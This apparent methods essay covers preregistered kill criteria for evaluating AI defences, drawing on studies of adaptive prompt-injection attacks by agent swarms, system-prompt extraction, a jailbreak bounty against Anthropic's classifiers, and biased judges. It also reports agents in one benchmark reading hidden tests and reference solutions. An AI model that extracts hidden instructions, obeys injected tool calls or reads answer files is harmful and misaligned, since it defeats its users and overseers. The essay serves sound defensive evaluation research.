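Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* how strongly a test's result depends on the attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which an AI agent uses software tools for a user and an attacker tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool. The call is usually harmless in itself, so a model cannot resist the attack just by recognising danger. Sixteen cooperating AI agents search for a working prompt injection, sharing at most 320 queries per scenario. A scenario counts as broken if any query succeeds.

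| Model attacked | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

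An evaluation of Gemini 4 Argon could report that attacks broke 0%, 13% or 34% of the scenarios, depending on the attacker and the number of queries. The first two results would meet a criterion that allowed at most 20%, but the third would not.

The rates also show no sign of levelling off by 320 queries. If every query had the same small, independent chance of success, 13% at 150 queries would imply about 26% at 320. The actual figure was 34%, although with only 100 scenarios the difference could be due to chance.

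The researchers switched off Google's additional protections for the Gemini models in these tests, so the figures apply to the models, not the finished products. In a separate comparison with those protections on, a different attacker limited to 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

### Defences that held

Some defences have survived adaptive attacks, and the strength of that evidence also depends on whether the defence could have failed the test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and let an automated attacker try to extract them. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. The attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the responses. Each leak scored from 0 to 1, with at least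 0.9 for a response containing all three secrets. In the main experiment, the researchers stopped when the score reached 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

After 25 rounds, none of the defences reached 0.9. With more rounds, a filter on incoming messages failed at round 39, written security rules at round 49 and marked-off user input at round 84. Two other ways of wording the model's instructions lasted until rounds 247 and 277. Anyone who had registered a limit of 25 rounds would have reported that all five defences survived.

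Output filtering lasted all 500 rounds. The filter was ordinary program code that blocked any response containing pieces of the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 make 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the number for each configuration.

The count of zero leaks is less informative than it looks because the judge, like the filter, searched for pieces of the hidden instructions. The filter would therefore normally block the responses that the judge would have counted as leaks. Both would have missed a secret that the model encoded or paraphrased, a gap that Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that the filter stopped exact copies, which matters for passwords, but it could hardly have detected secrets that escaped in another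 form.

They also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But by their own stopping rule, the 0.9 criterion, one configuration survived. It combined all the defences except the output filter and leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, with a highest score of 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so no response contained a complete secret. The leaks were fragments of the instructions or the assistant's name.

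In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, which checks each action an AI agent proposes against a set of permissions outside the model. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security company, and describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. With a small open-weight model, static attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% with it. Their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

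An adaptive attacker can always use the static attack, so, as with image classifiers, a lower success rate for the adaptive attack suggests that it is weak. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the wording meant to fool the permission system also made the agent less likely to obey the attacker's instructions. Attacks never succeeded on one of the three groups of tasks, even without a defence, so that group could not show whether Progent helped. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

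Before reporting their results, the researchers said what each outcome would mean. A rate near zero under a strong, optimised attack would be evidence that this kind of defence improves on earlier ones, and a large rise would mean that the field was repeating its mistake. But they set no number for either outcome and no standard for a strong attack, and the low rate they found under a weak attack fits neither.

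### A bounty with a defined losing outcome

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested Constitutional Classifiers as a defence against universal jailbreaks (single methods that work on many harmful requests). The classifiers are separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

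Before outsiders began their attacks, Anthropic defined a successful attack as a single jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. It offered up to $15,000 for one. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months, and that none had succeeded.

A jailbreak that worked on nine of the ten questions would not have met the target, so the result does not rule out serious partial failures. It is consistent with the claim about universal jailbreaks but is weak evidence about attacks on single questions. The tested version also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so it would have failed a reasonable limit on lost usefulness.

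Anthropic then built a more practical version of the defence and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. According to the company, 339 people took part and four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This version therefore failed the test. The version, the questions and the participants had all changed since the earlier test, so the two results are not enough to tell which change led to the different outcome.

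Neither test was a full kill criterion, because a successful participant earned money but Anthropic did not have to withdraw any stated claim. The definition of success still made the result hard to explain away. Once someone had found a universal jailbreak in the second test, Anthropic could not say that nobody had won, as it could after the first.

### Registering the attacker instead of the attack

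A serious objection to setting kill criteria for adaptive attacks is that nobody can describe such an attack in a registration written before the defence is complete, because Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed afterwards. The work of Tramèr and colleagues suggests that no standard recipe could replace an adaptive attack. If authors did name a particular attack, they could also adjust the defence to stop only that one.

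But a registration can set the terms of the test without naming the attack, as a safe's rating does. It can state what attackers may see and change, how much time and computing they get, when the test stops, and which result counts as a break. For Rewrite-First, the invented defence from the first section, the extra clause might read as follows.

> Four outside testers will receive the code, the paraphrasing instructions and the judge. They may query the complete system but may not alter the models. Each tester has 100 hours and 5,000 queries per model, and may apply lessons from one document to the next. Testing on each model ends only when the testers have broken every document or used up the budget. A document counts as broken if any query makes the model obey the planted instruction. We will withdraw the claim that Rewrite-First withstands informed attackers if the testers break more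 than 20 of 100 new documents on any model. A result of 20 or fewer counts only if four equally experienced testers, under the same limits, break at least 80 of the 100 documents when the defence is removed.

Each item has made a difference to real results. Knowing the defence raised attackers' success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%. Extra rounds turned five apparent successes in the secrets experiment into failures. Attackers also did better when they could apply earlier lessons. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of strategies, it broke 66% of the scenarios in 150 queries. When the attacking agents started with an empty list and added to it after each success, they broke 95%.

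Athalye and colleagues would object to the limit on queries. They argue that it makes no sense to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially, because a defence that only slows an attack has not made the model more robust. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that a defence provides no real security if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

They are right about what a defence must achieve, but every experiment has to end at some point. A registered budget shows readers where it ended and how much the attackers tried. If Rewrite-First passes, its authors may claim that it withstood four informed testers for 100 hours each, but not that it is secure, because a tester could still break it in the 101st hour.

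Authors could still choose a budget so small that the defence is bound to pass. Requiring the attack to break the undefended system only partly prevents this. In the study by Deep and colleagues, the attacker extracted everything from the undefended model within 25 rounds, so a 25-round budget would have met the requirement and still missed all five later failures. A planted weakness inside the defended system, as in the binarization test, is a better check because the attacker must get past the defence to find it. Outside testers who earn money for each break also have less reason than the authors to stop early.

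The attacker's skill is the hardest item to specify in advance, because it changes over time. A test registered with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have found no breaks of Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. A stronger attacker broke it in 13 of them with the same number of queries. Authors can name the attacker and set a date after which the claim expires unless someone repeats the test with the best attacker then available.

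## From system claim to benchmark finding: DreamBench-SWE

Researchers can decide in advance what they will still publish if their main claim fails. Singh (2026) did this before the main experiment in *DreamBench-SWE*, an August preprint by one independent researcher. The paper is about memory in AI agents that write software over several sessions, not defence against attackers. But like many defence papers, it compares a proposed system with a simple rival on a test that the system's developer built.

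### The benchmark and its traps

The benchmark has 60 traps, each a sequence of three coding sessions on one project. In the first two sessions, the agent comes across a fact, such as a reviewer's rule that exports from one module must carry a particular marker. In the third session, the agent gets a task whose hidden tests pass only if its code reproduces that marker exactly. The marker is an arbitrary string that does not appear in the third task or in any file the agent can open, so the agent must have kept it in memory. A random-number generator produced the strings for the new traps.

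Eighteen traps test exact recall. The other 42 fall into nine groups that test, for example, whether the agent drops an outdated fact, applies a rule only where it belongs, or ignores a lesson that turned out to be false.

Singh's hybrid system kept a copy of each event and, between sessions, sorted memories by type, repaired contradictions and marked stale facts. The rival system kept only a word-for-word record of each event. Each system attempted every trap three times, making 180 attempts.

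### Separate criteria for the system and the benchmark

Singh froze the registration in the project's own repository on 4 July 2026, before writing the new traps. An earlier experiment with 22 traps had failed to show that the hybrid was better (it passed 52 of 66 attempts, against 48 for the rival), so Singh wrote the fallback knowing that the system might well fall short again.

The primary test compared the two systems trap by trap. For each trap t, let dₜ be the number of attempts that only the hybrid passed minus the number that only the rival passed, and let D be the sum of dₜ over all traps. If the systems are equally good, each dₜ is as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is the share of all possible assignments of signs to the dₜ values that give a total at least as far from zero as D. The test flips signs by trap rather than by attempt because three attempts at the same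 trap tend to succeed or fail together.

Singh could claim that the hybrid was better only if D was positive and the p-value was below 0.05 after Holm's correction for six comparisons. Otherwise, the paper had to state that the experiment did not establish that the hybrid was better, and could not substitute a favourable subgroup or secondary test for the main result.

The hybrid's failure to beat its rival was "explicitly not a kill", provided that the new groups of traps separated the systems. The benchmark had its own kill criteria. One would have killed what Singh calls the "top-venue benchmark claim" if the best system passed less than 15% of attempts in three or more of the new groups. Other rules would have stopped the experiment or reduced it to a pilot if the hidden tests leaked, one system read another's memory, an agent without memory passed more than half of the final tasks, or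 any trap was changed after someone had seen the results.

This difference in treatment makes sense because a sound test that finds no advantage for the hybrid still measures how the systems perform. If agents can read the answers, the scores don't measure memory, and both claims fail. This had already happened in an early run, when agents could open files outside their project, including the hidden tests and the reference solutions. Singh stopped using those results as evidence and reran the experiment in isolated containers.

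Singh also listed claims the paper could not make whatever the outcome. It could not present a failure to find a difference as proof that two systems were equal. It could not describe the rival as Mem0, the memory product that inspired it, or claim that the results applied broadly to real software projects. The list also banned practices such as removing traps after seeing the results. The ban on claiming equality would be useful in defence papers, where a small test that finds no significant drop in accuracy may be taken as proof that the defence causes none.

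### The results

The table gives the number of attempts passed, out of 180, in the main study and in a second study that Singh registered separately and ran ten days later on the same traps.

| System | Main study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 21 | 21 |
| Word-for-word record | 89 | 82 |
| Hybrid | 95 | 83 |
| Mem0, set to store text literally | 20 | 97 |

In the main study, D was +6 (p = 0.52 before correction, 1.0 after). None of the six comparisons was significant. Singh reported that the experiment did not establish an advantage for the hybrid.

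Even the small lead depended on two groups of traps that Singh declared invalid under the registered rule. One tested whether the agent ignored a false lesson, and the other tested whether it left irrelevant memories alone. They were invalid because the agent without memory passed all 18 attempts in these groups, leaving no room for memory to help. Without them, the rival leads by 89 to 86.

The rule suited these two groups badly. An agent with no memory cannot act on a false lesson, so it ought to pass. The groups also separated the systems sharply. The word-for-word record failed all 18 attempts, while a version of Singh's system without the copied events passed all 18. A better check would have tested whether stored memories could make an agent fail. The admission check cannot have worked as intended either, because it required an agent without memory to fail each new trap. Singh still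 applied the registered rule and made no claim about these groups.

The benchmark narrowly avoided meeting its own kill criterion. The criterion would have been met if no system had passed more than 2 of 18 attempts at the new traps on scope, 1 of 12 at those on contradictions and 1 of 9 at those on combining facts. The best results from any system were 4, 3 and 3. None of these three results differs significantly from the zero scored without memory, even if every attempt counts as independent. The evidence that the benchmark distinguishes between systems comes mainly from the traps on exact recall, choosing among similar facts and dropping outdated ones.

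In the second study, all three systems with memory beat the one without, with corrected p-values below 0.002. This supports the benchmark claim, but the test was easy to pass because the traps were designed to require memory.

Singh missed other registered targets and narrowed the claims to match. To show that it could do ordinary coding, the agent without memory had to pass 80% of the tasks in the first two sessions. It passed 287 of 360, one short of the target, so Singh did not treat every failure in the third session as a failure of memory. A second language model failed its warm-up test. The registration named two more models to try in turn, but the study ended with full results for only one model, so Singh made no claim about others.

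### What a negative benchmark note needs

A benchmark note reporting a negative result for a defence needs a test that passed its validity checks. Otherwise, a flaw in the experiment could explain the failure.

The implementation must also be competent. Mem0's literal setting passed 20 attempts in the main study, about the same as no memory, and 97 in the second study, more than any other system. A note based on the first result would have been misleading. Singh audited failed Mem0 attempts and found that the agent had often retrieved the right memory, but with the arbitrary string altered. In the second study, Singh evaluated outside products only after they passed conformance checks. The low score therefore probably came from the setup, although the hosted service may also have changed between the studies. Before reporting that someone else's defence failed, researchers should reproduce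 a result that its developers obtained.

The interval around the result must be narrow enough to exclude a useful effect. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +12 percentage points for the hybrid's advantage. Twelve points would be a valuable improvement, so the study cannot show that the extra processing is useless. Singh had calculated that even if no trap ended in a tie, one system would need to win 39 of the 60 traps for an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. With one deciding attempt per trap, that is an advantage of 10 points. If the measured advantage had been exactly zero, the study would have needed about 170 traps to exclude a 5-point advantage.

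The note about Rewrite-First, the invented defence, does better on this count. The interval for the reduction in model B's attack rate in French is about 0 to 14 points, while the kill criterion required 31. The defence may have had a small effect, but the data rule out one large enough to meet the criterion.

Finally, other researchers need the data to check the analysis. Singh released the trap records, code and summary results, which let them do this. The public package leaves out the hidden tests and the full raw results. Keeping the tests private prevents future models from training on them, but it also prevents outsiders from scoring a new system with the package alone. Defence researchers face a similar choice about working attack prompts. They can at least publish the outputs and the judge's verdicts, and give the prompts to reviewers.

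### Repairing a rule after it fails

Some researchers respond to a failed criterion by repairing the rule and testing it again. The "kill ledger" in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* records several such repairs. The paper is about predicting when a small language model will learn, during training, to copy patterns from earlier in a text. A simpler internal mechanism forms first and serves as the alarm. The original rule was that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 training steps after the alarm. It passed two blind tests, with 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 runs inside the interval.

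A further registered experiment contradicted the rule. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step had nearly the same effect. The study had set out to find one external clock that determined the gap and found none, which met a kill criterion. Looking back over 80 runs, the author noticed that the alarm came at about 84% of the time to the event, which suggested multiplying the alarm time by 1.19 instead of adding a fixed number of steps.

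The author treated this as exploratory, froze an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and then trained new models at a learning rate not used before. All five new runs fell inside the interval. The procedure was right, but the test was lenient. The interval was wide enough to cover all 80 earlier runs, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

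The author also built an artificial language in which the simpler mechanism would form even in models that could not learn to copy. As predicted, the alarm went off falsely in all ten of these models. A stricter alarm, which also required early signs of copying, gave no false alarms. This repair needed no extra test because the registration had already specified the stricter alarm, so the results could not have influenced its design.

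The author abandoned other ideas, including an alarm that the ledger lists as dead. It had given 34,200 steps of warning on earlier data but went off falsely on fresh runs.

### A failed test that stayed failed

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (November 2026) kept a failed verdict despite having a good explanation for the failure. The study tested whether a language model holds information about an option it does not choose. The model read a description of a small network with two branches and chose one branch. Sion trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to identify a point on the other branch. An answer counted only if the probe was right on both of two closely related networks, which would happen by chance about 2.8% of the time.

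Sion fixed the probe, then opened a locked test set once. The probe had to beat four comparison methods to succeed. On 293 pairs it scored 0.020, while a method that used only features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. The probe clearly beat only one of the four, so it failed. Development data had already suggested this result, but Sion did not change the criterion.

Later work on the development data showed that the probe could not reliably identify points on the chosen branch even when they were printed in the prompt. It was therefore unlikely to detect anything less obvious, and its failure was weak evidence about what the model represents. Sion still writes that the verdict "cannot be retrospectively reframed as success", and did not use the opened test set to choose a new method.

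An improved probe scored 0.688 on the development data. But there were only two possible points, one on each branch, and a method that identified the chosen point and picked the other scored 0.818. Sion had already prepared a new locked test but cancelled it, because no amount of new data could have distinguished the two explanations.

The next design removed that shortcut and added sensitivity controls, which test whether a probe can find something known to be there. On the first attempt, the probe scored 0.399 on a control that required 0.80, so Sion called its chance-level result on the unchosen branch inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer of the model, the probe scored 0.886 on the control and 0.521 on the unchosen branch, where guessing gives 0.50. Because the probe had passed its controls, the interval of 0.480 to 0.557 for the unchosen branch makes a large effect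 unlikely for this probe in this task, though another probe might still find one.

Sion kept this result exploratory and did not run another locked test. With about 600 groups of networks, that test would have had only a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02.

### When a repair needs fresh data

A repair needs fresh data whenever the results could have influenced it. The new forecasting formula needed fresh data because its author found it in the completed runs. The stricter alarm did not, and neither does a repair made before data collection, such as Sion's replacement of a faulty significance rule in the redesigned study.

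The data must be new in whatever respect the repair could have been fitted to. Singh's second study used new runs but the same 60 traps, so it tested whether the results would repeat, not whether they would hold on other traps. Suppose Rewrite-First is repaired after the French failure by translating every document into English first. Rerunning the same 400 documents would mainly show that the repair works on the cases used to develop it. A new test would need documents and languages that were not used in making the repair, and attackers who know about the translation step, since a changed defence is a new target for adaptive attacks.

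### The case for publishing failures, and a worry about it

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning venues should publish more negative results. They define a negative result as a failure to reject the hypothesis that a method predicts no better than existing methods. The definition covers new methods that do not outperform existing ones and established methods that do worse than expected. The broken defences in the previous section resemble the second type, which Karl and colleagues consider easier to publish. A negative benchmark note by a defence's own authors would usually be of the first type.

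Their practical argument is that unreported failures cause waste, because other groups will spend time and computing power on the same ideas. A reader of a reported failure might also see how to fix the method. They infer the waste mainly from the growth of the field and do not measure it, but the reasoning is plausible. It applies strongly to defences, because a team that hasn't heard of a failure may deploy the defence as well as repeat the research.

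They also argue that rewarding better scores discourages risky ideas, and that better scores are weak evidence of usefulness. They cite a review of 62 machine-learning studies, selected from 2,212, on diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course. The review found no model fit for clinical use. In some prediction competitions, the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Selective publication of successes also distorts the literature, as a later section discusses. Karl and colleagues admit that venues have rejected some of their papers for uncompetitive results, and they do not want negative results to make up most publications.

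However, a guaranteed fallback could remove the risk of running a weak project. If researchers can publish whatever happens, they have less reason to choose a promising defence or implement it well, and careless work is the quickest way to a negative result. Singh's fallback was not guaranteed, because the benchmark could also have failed. A negative benchmark note would not be guaranteed either, since its requirements would rule out careless implementations and tests too small to exclude a useful effect.

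Those requirements would still let through a careful test of a defence that nobody expected to work. Reviewers could screen out such projects by asking, before the experiment, who would act differently if the defence failed. Paraphrasing passes this screen because it is easy to apply and many developers might try it. A defence that reversed the word order of every document would be screened out because nobody would have used it.

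## Criteria that were themselves faulty

A kill criterion can give the wrong result even when researchers register it in advance and follow it. Weak attacks have let bad defences pass, and one undefended model in the Fool's Gold tests already met an absolute threshold. The measured quantity may also be too noisy for the threshold, the sample too small or the judge biased, or the code may not implement the written rule.

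### Thresholds that the judge could not meet

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set out to test whether a language model can tell from a partly finished solution whether the final answer will be correct. They used the model as a judge through a shared online service. Many defence papers count successful attacks with the same kind of judge, though this study is not about defences. The judge first had to pass consistency tests, with thresholds that Zhu and Zhang set themselves and recorded in their own files. It failed in both campaigns, so they never reached the main question.

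In the first campaign, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge saw one solution at a time, cut off after 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its steps, and gave the probability that the final answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of the measurements and compared how the two passes ranked each problem's four solutions. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. They required a median correlation of 0.90 and obtained 0.400.

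The probabilities themselves had barely moved, with a median change of 0.007, but there was almost nothing to rank. Only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions among the four. The smallest gap between two solutions' probabilities had a median of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 12 of the 32 repeated groups contained exact ties. Noise of 0.007 reorders solutions this close together at random.

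In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. A day later, the researchers sent 100 identical requests again and required the same complete ranking in at least 99, but got it in only 78. They first blamed overnight changes to the service, but a later experiment found almost the same agreement within a day (0.805) as between days (0.800). Across four providers, the median agreement within a day ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. If the 100 requests were independent, even the most consistent provider would pass about once in 27,000 tries. For a judge running on a private server, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet, counting only well-formed replies, and 89.3% under load.

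The second threshold was especially hard to meet because a ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and a single swap made the whole ranking count as different. In the same 100 replays, the judge kept its first choice 95 times and ordered 98.6% of pairs the same way. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching to either of these measures afterwards, so the result still counted as a failure.

They conclude that both gates "tested nothing" because no judge of this class could have passed. The evidence is good for the replay gate, since they measured several judges. For the ranking gate, they had only one judge, one set of problems, and a simulation in which even averaging over the equivalent of 748,000 calls never produced a pass in 500 attempts. The conclusion also goes a little too far. If the main study needed stable rankings, it was correct to stop it when the gate failed, and the mistake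 was discovering the instability so late.

The two campaigns used 52,988 request attempts and cost about 31 yuan, or a few dollars. The 1,000 later calls that showed the replay threshold was unreachable were 2% of that volume and cost about 3 yuan. Zhu and Zhang say that a pilot of this size would have revealed the faults in both gates. Those calls tested only the replay gate, but the repeated measurements that revealed the ranking gate's fault took just 272 more calls.

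### Pilot, simulate, freeze

To avoid faulty criteria, Zhu and Zhang propose that researchers first run a pilot to measure how much repeated readings differ and how far apart the things they want to distinguish are. Researchers then test the proposed rule in many simulations, using artificial data from a sound instrument and a degraded one. They freeze the threshold only if the sound instrument passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. Zhu and Zhang already had a suitable simulator, but they used it only after the failure.

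The replay gate would have failed this check even with an excellent judge. A judge with a true agreement rate of 0.99 will match at least 99 of 100 rankings only 74% of the time. Combining several rankings into one before each comparison would help. In a simulation based on one judge's errors, two combined rankings agreed exactly 94% of the time when each combined three calls, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. Zhu and Zhang suggest five to nine calls, but a judge with 98% agreement, the rate at five calls, would still fail the original gate more often than not.

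Researchers might use the pilot to find a threshold their defence can meet. They can largely avoid this by keeping the defence off during the pilot and measuring only the undefended system, the clean floor and the judge. They should base the smallest reduction worth having on the claim. If the pilot shows that the experiment could not detect a reduction of that size, they should improve the measurement or enlarge the sample rather than change the threshold.

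Pilots also stopped work in two other studies. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), the pilot met its pre-set stop conditions in 23 instances, and the researchers abandoned that version of the plan. They then set new conditions and checked them against the same pilot data. None was met, but this is weak reassurance because they had already seen the data. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) had a gate between the pilot and the main data collection. One system scored 0.0128 on one dataset against a required 0.013, and the researchers kept the decision not to continue with it.

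*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a study of the side effects of removing a model's refusals, registered a prediction about decisions made with a confidence of 0.45 or less. At most 0.2% of decisions in any of the four conditions were that uncertain, so there was almost nothing to test, and the researchers reported the prediction as not confirmed. When they raised the limit to 0.60 after seeing the data, the effect in one model ran opposite to the prediction. A short pilot that counted low-confidence decisions would have shown that the original limit was too low.

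### How sample size changes the verdict

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time without a defence, and the rule kills the defence if the measured reduction is under 10 percentage points. The researchers test n independent prompts in each arm, one without the defence and one with it. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured reduction is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

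For a useless defence, both rates are 0.5. With 200 prompts per arm, the standard error is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05, or 5 points. The defence survives only if chance produces a reduction of at least 10 points, or two standard errors, which happens about 2% of the time.

A good defence might cut the rate from 50% to 30%. The standard error of the measured reduction is √(0.25/200 + 0.21/200) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The rule kills this defence if the measured reduction is below 10 points, which is about 2.1 standard errors below the true 20. This also happens about 2% of the time.

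With 50 prompts per arm, the standard errors double to about 10 points. The same 10-point distance is then only about one standard error, and the two error rates rise to about 16% and 15%.

| Prompts per arm | Useless defence survives | Rule kills a true 20-point reduction | Rule kills a true 15-point reduction | Rule kills a true 10-point reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
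| 100 | 8% | 7% | 23% | 50% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% | 15% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7% | 50% |

The last column does not change with sample size. If the true reduction is 10 points, the same as the threshold, more prompts bring the measured reductions closer to 10 points, but about half still fall below the threshold.

These figures use the normal approximation, which ignores that successes come in whole numbers. With 50 prompts, the exact calculation gives about 18% for the useless defence and 13% for the 20-point reduction. On either calculation, 50 prompts are too few to meet Zhu and Zhang's 90% and 10% standard, while 100 are enough.

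To choose a sample size, let d be the distance between the true reduction and the threshold. Then

n = z²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²,

where z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The useless defence needs 136 prompts per arm. Halving d quadruples the number of prompts.

The same effect appears in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), which compares the extreme ends of models' score distributions. Its registered rule declared a hypothesis "killed" unless at least one eligible pair of conditions had an estimated difference above 0.10 and confidence intervals that did not overlap. The researchers chose a sample large enough to give an ordinary test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. They report that under their stricter rule, a pair with a true difference of exactly 0.10 would pass only about 46% of the time. The true difference had to be about 0.15 for an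 80% chance of passing.

One remedy is to set the threshold well below the smallest reduction that would make the defence useful. A 10-point threshold works well if a useful defence needs a 20-point reduction, and badly if 10 points would be enough. Another remedy is to allow a third verdict: the rule could kill the claim if the whole 95% interval lies below 10 points, uphold it if the whole interval lies above, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. With 200 prompts per arm, a measured reduction of 10 points would be inconclusive because its interval is about 0 to 20. Researchers could exploit this rule by running an experiment too small to kill any claim, so an inconclusive result must not count as support for the defence.

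The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Two hundred prompts made by paraphrasing 40 templates five times each may carry little more information than 40 prompts, which is worse than the first row of the table. Using the same prompts in both arms usually helps, because differences in prompt difficulty then largely cancel out.

### A judge that counted the defence's own words

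A larger sample reduces random error but not bias in the scoring. In *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026) audited their own earlier tests of defences for models that read both images and text. One defence told the model to reason about whether each request was harmful, illegal or unethical before responding. The scoring rule treated words such as "harmful" and "unethical" as signs of refusal. If a model wrote that a request was "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answered it, the rule counted the response as a refusal.

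The rule flagged 7,532 of 28,000 outputs for harmless questions (27%) as refusals. A language-model judge examined most of the flagged outputs and a sample of the rest, which gave an estimate of about 138 refusals. The judge classed 7,376 of the flagged outputs as ordinary answers. Of these, 6,648 came from configurations with the reasoning instruction, and 96% of those repeated the instruction's standard wording.

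The same fault could have led to wrongly rejecting the defence or wrongly accepting it. Under a limit on refusals of harmless questions, the defence would have been rejected for refusals that mostly never happened. In tests with harmful requests, the rule counted any output with a refusal word as safe, so the defence could have been credited with blocking attacks that had worked. Adding two prompt defences together raised the safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test set, but Nutfullin and colleagues cannot tell how much of the rise was real because they no longer have the individual outputs.

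The formula for judge error in the first section shows why a difference in that error between arms matters so much. Suppose the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failed ones, in both arms. A true 20-point reduction then measures as 16 points. With 200 prompts per arm, the 10-point rule kills this good defence about 11% of the time, instead of 2% with a perfect judge. But a useless defence still shows no reduction on average.

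Now suppose the defence's wording makes the judge miss more successful attacks, so that it catches only 60% of them in the defended arm. If the defence is useless, the true rate is 50% in both arms, and the expected measured rates are

- without the defence, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50;
- with the defence, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35.

The defence appears to reduce attacks by 15 points, and collecting more data makes it more likely to wrongly pass the 10-point rule. It passes about 85% of the time with 200 prompts per arm, and more than 99.9% of the time with 2,000.

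Replacing the keyword rule with a language model still leaves some judge error. The judge in the audit saw only the first 1,500 characters of each output and did not see the question. Among the 580 outputs with two labels each, the labels agreed on 95.3%, but the agreement score for refusals alone was 18.2%. These figures imply that the labels conflicted on 27 outputs and that both were "refusal" on only three. The estimate of 138 refusals is therefore rough, and small differences between defences mean little.

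Nutfullin and colleagues cite the 95.3% as evidence that the judge did not miss thousands of refusals. The argument is weak because a judge that missed every refusal would agree with itself perfectly. The repeated wording is better evidence because it explains why the keyword rule flagged those outputs.

A judge's errors can also come from the answer format it is given. In an early version of their experiment, Zhu and Zhang asked the judge to reply with A or B. When they swapped which letter meant "correct", the ranking of solutions tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.63. They then asked each question both ways and averaged the results, which removed most of this bias.

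### Code that did not implement the written rule

Even a well-chosen threshold has no effect if the program that applies it has a bug. In *Nothing Breaks*, Han (2026) built a tool to check whether changing a server's settings would make some of its users lose protection against future quantum computers. Han had registered a rule to end the study if the tool's verdict differed from the known answer on any of 18 test cases. In one case, the tool gave no verdict because a bug made a running server look as if it had never started.

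The run violated the written rule, but the program that checked the rule did not count missing verdicts as disagreements. It therefore printed "KILL-1 did not fire" and continued to the next stage, which measured the tool's speed. Han followed the written rule, discarded the run and started a separately registered version. The corrected tool gave the right verdict in all 18 cases.

Han concludes that "a frozen implementation is not a frozen rule". If the registration had contained only code, the printed message would have been the official verdict. A registration should therefore include both the text and the code, and specify that the text prevails if they conflict.

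Zhu and Zhang had a similar bug in their program, which was supposed to leave at least two hours between rounds of testing. It did not recognise the labels in a new plan and let a round begin after 10.6 minutes. They stopped after 618 attempts and excluded them all. In both studies, the program accepted input it could not interpret. They recommend that programs stop by default when this happens.

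Sometimes researchers discover a mistake only after they have collected the data. In another of Han's experiments, a check meant to exclude runs that wrote files to forbidden places flagged all 120 runs. A harmless line in the template that every run started from had triggered it. Applying the check would have left no data, so Han corrected it and disclosed the change. The correction is defensible because the error was visible in the template alone, which contained no results.

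### Checking a threshold before freezing it

The halving rule for Rewrite-First, the invented defence from the first section, would fail a simple simulation. It applies to nine combinations with 400 documents each, and one failure is enough to kill the claim. Suppose the baseline is 0.62 everywhere, so the limit is 0.31, and the defence truly holds the rate at 0.28. The standard error of the gap between the residual rate and half the baseline is

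√[0.28 × 0.72/400 + ¼ × 0.62 × 0.38/400] = 0.026.

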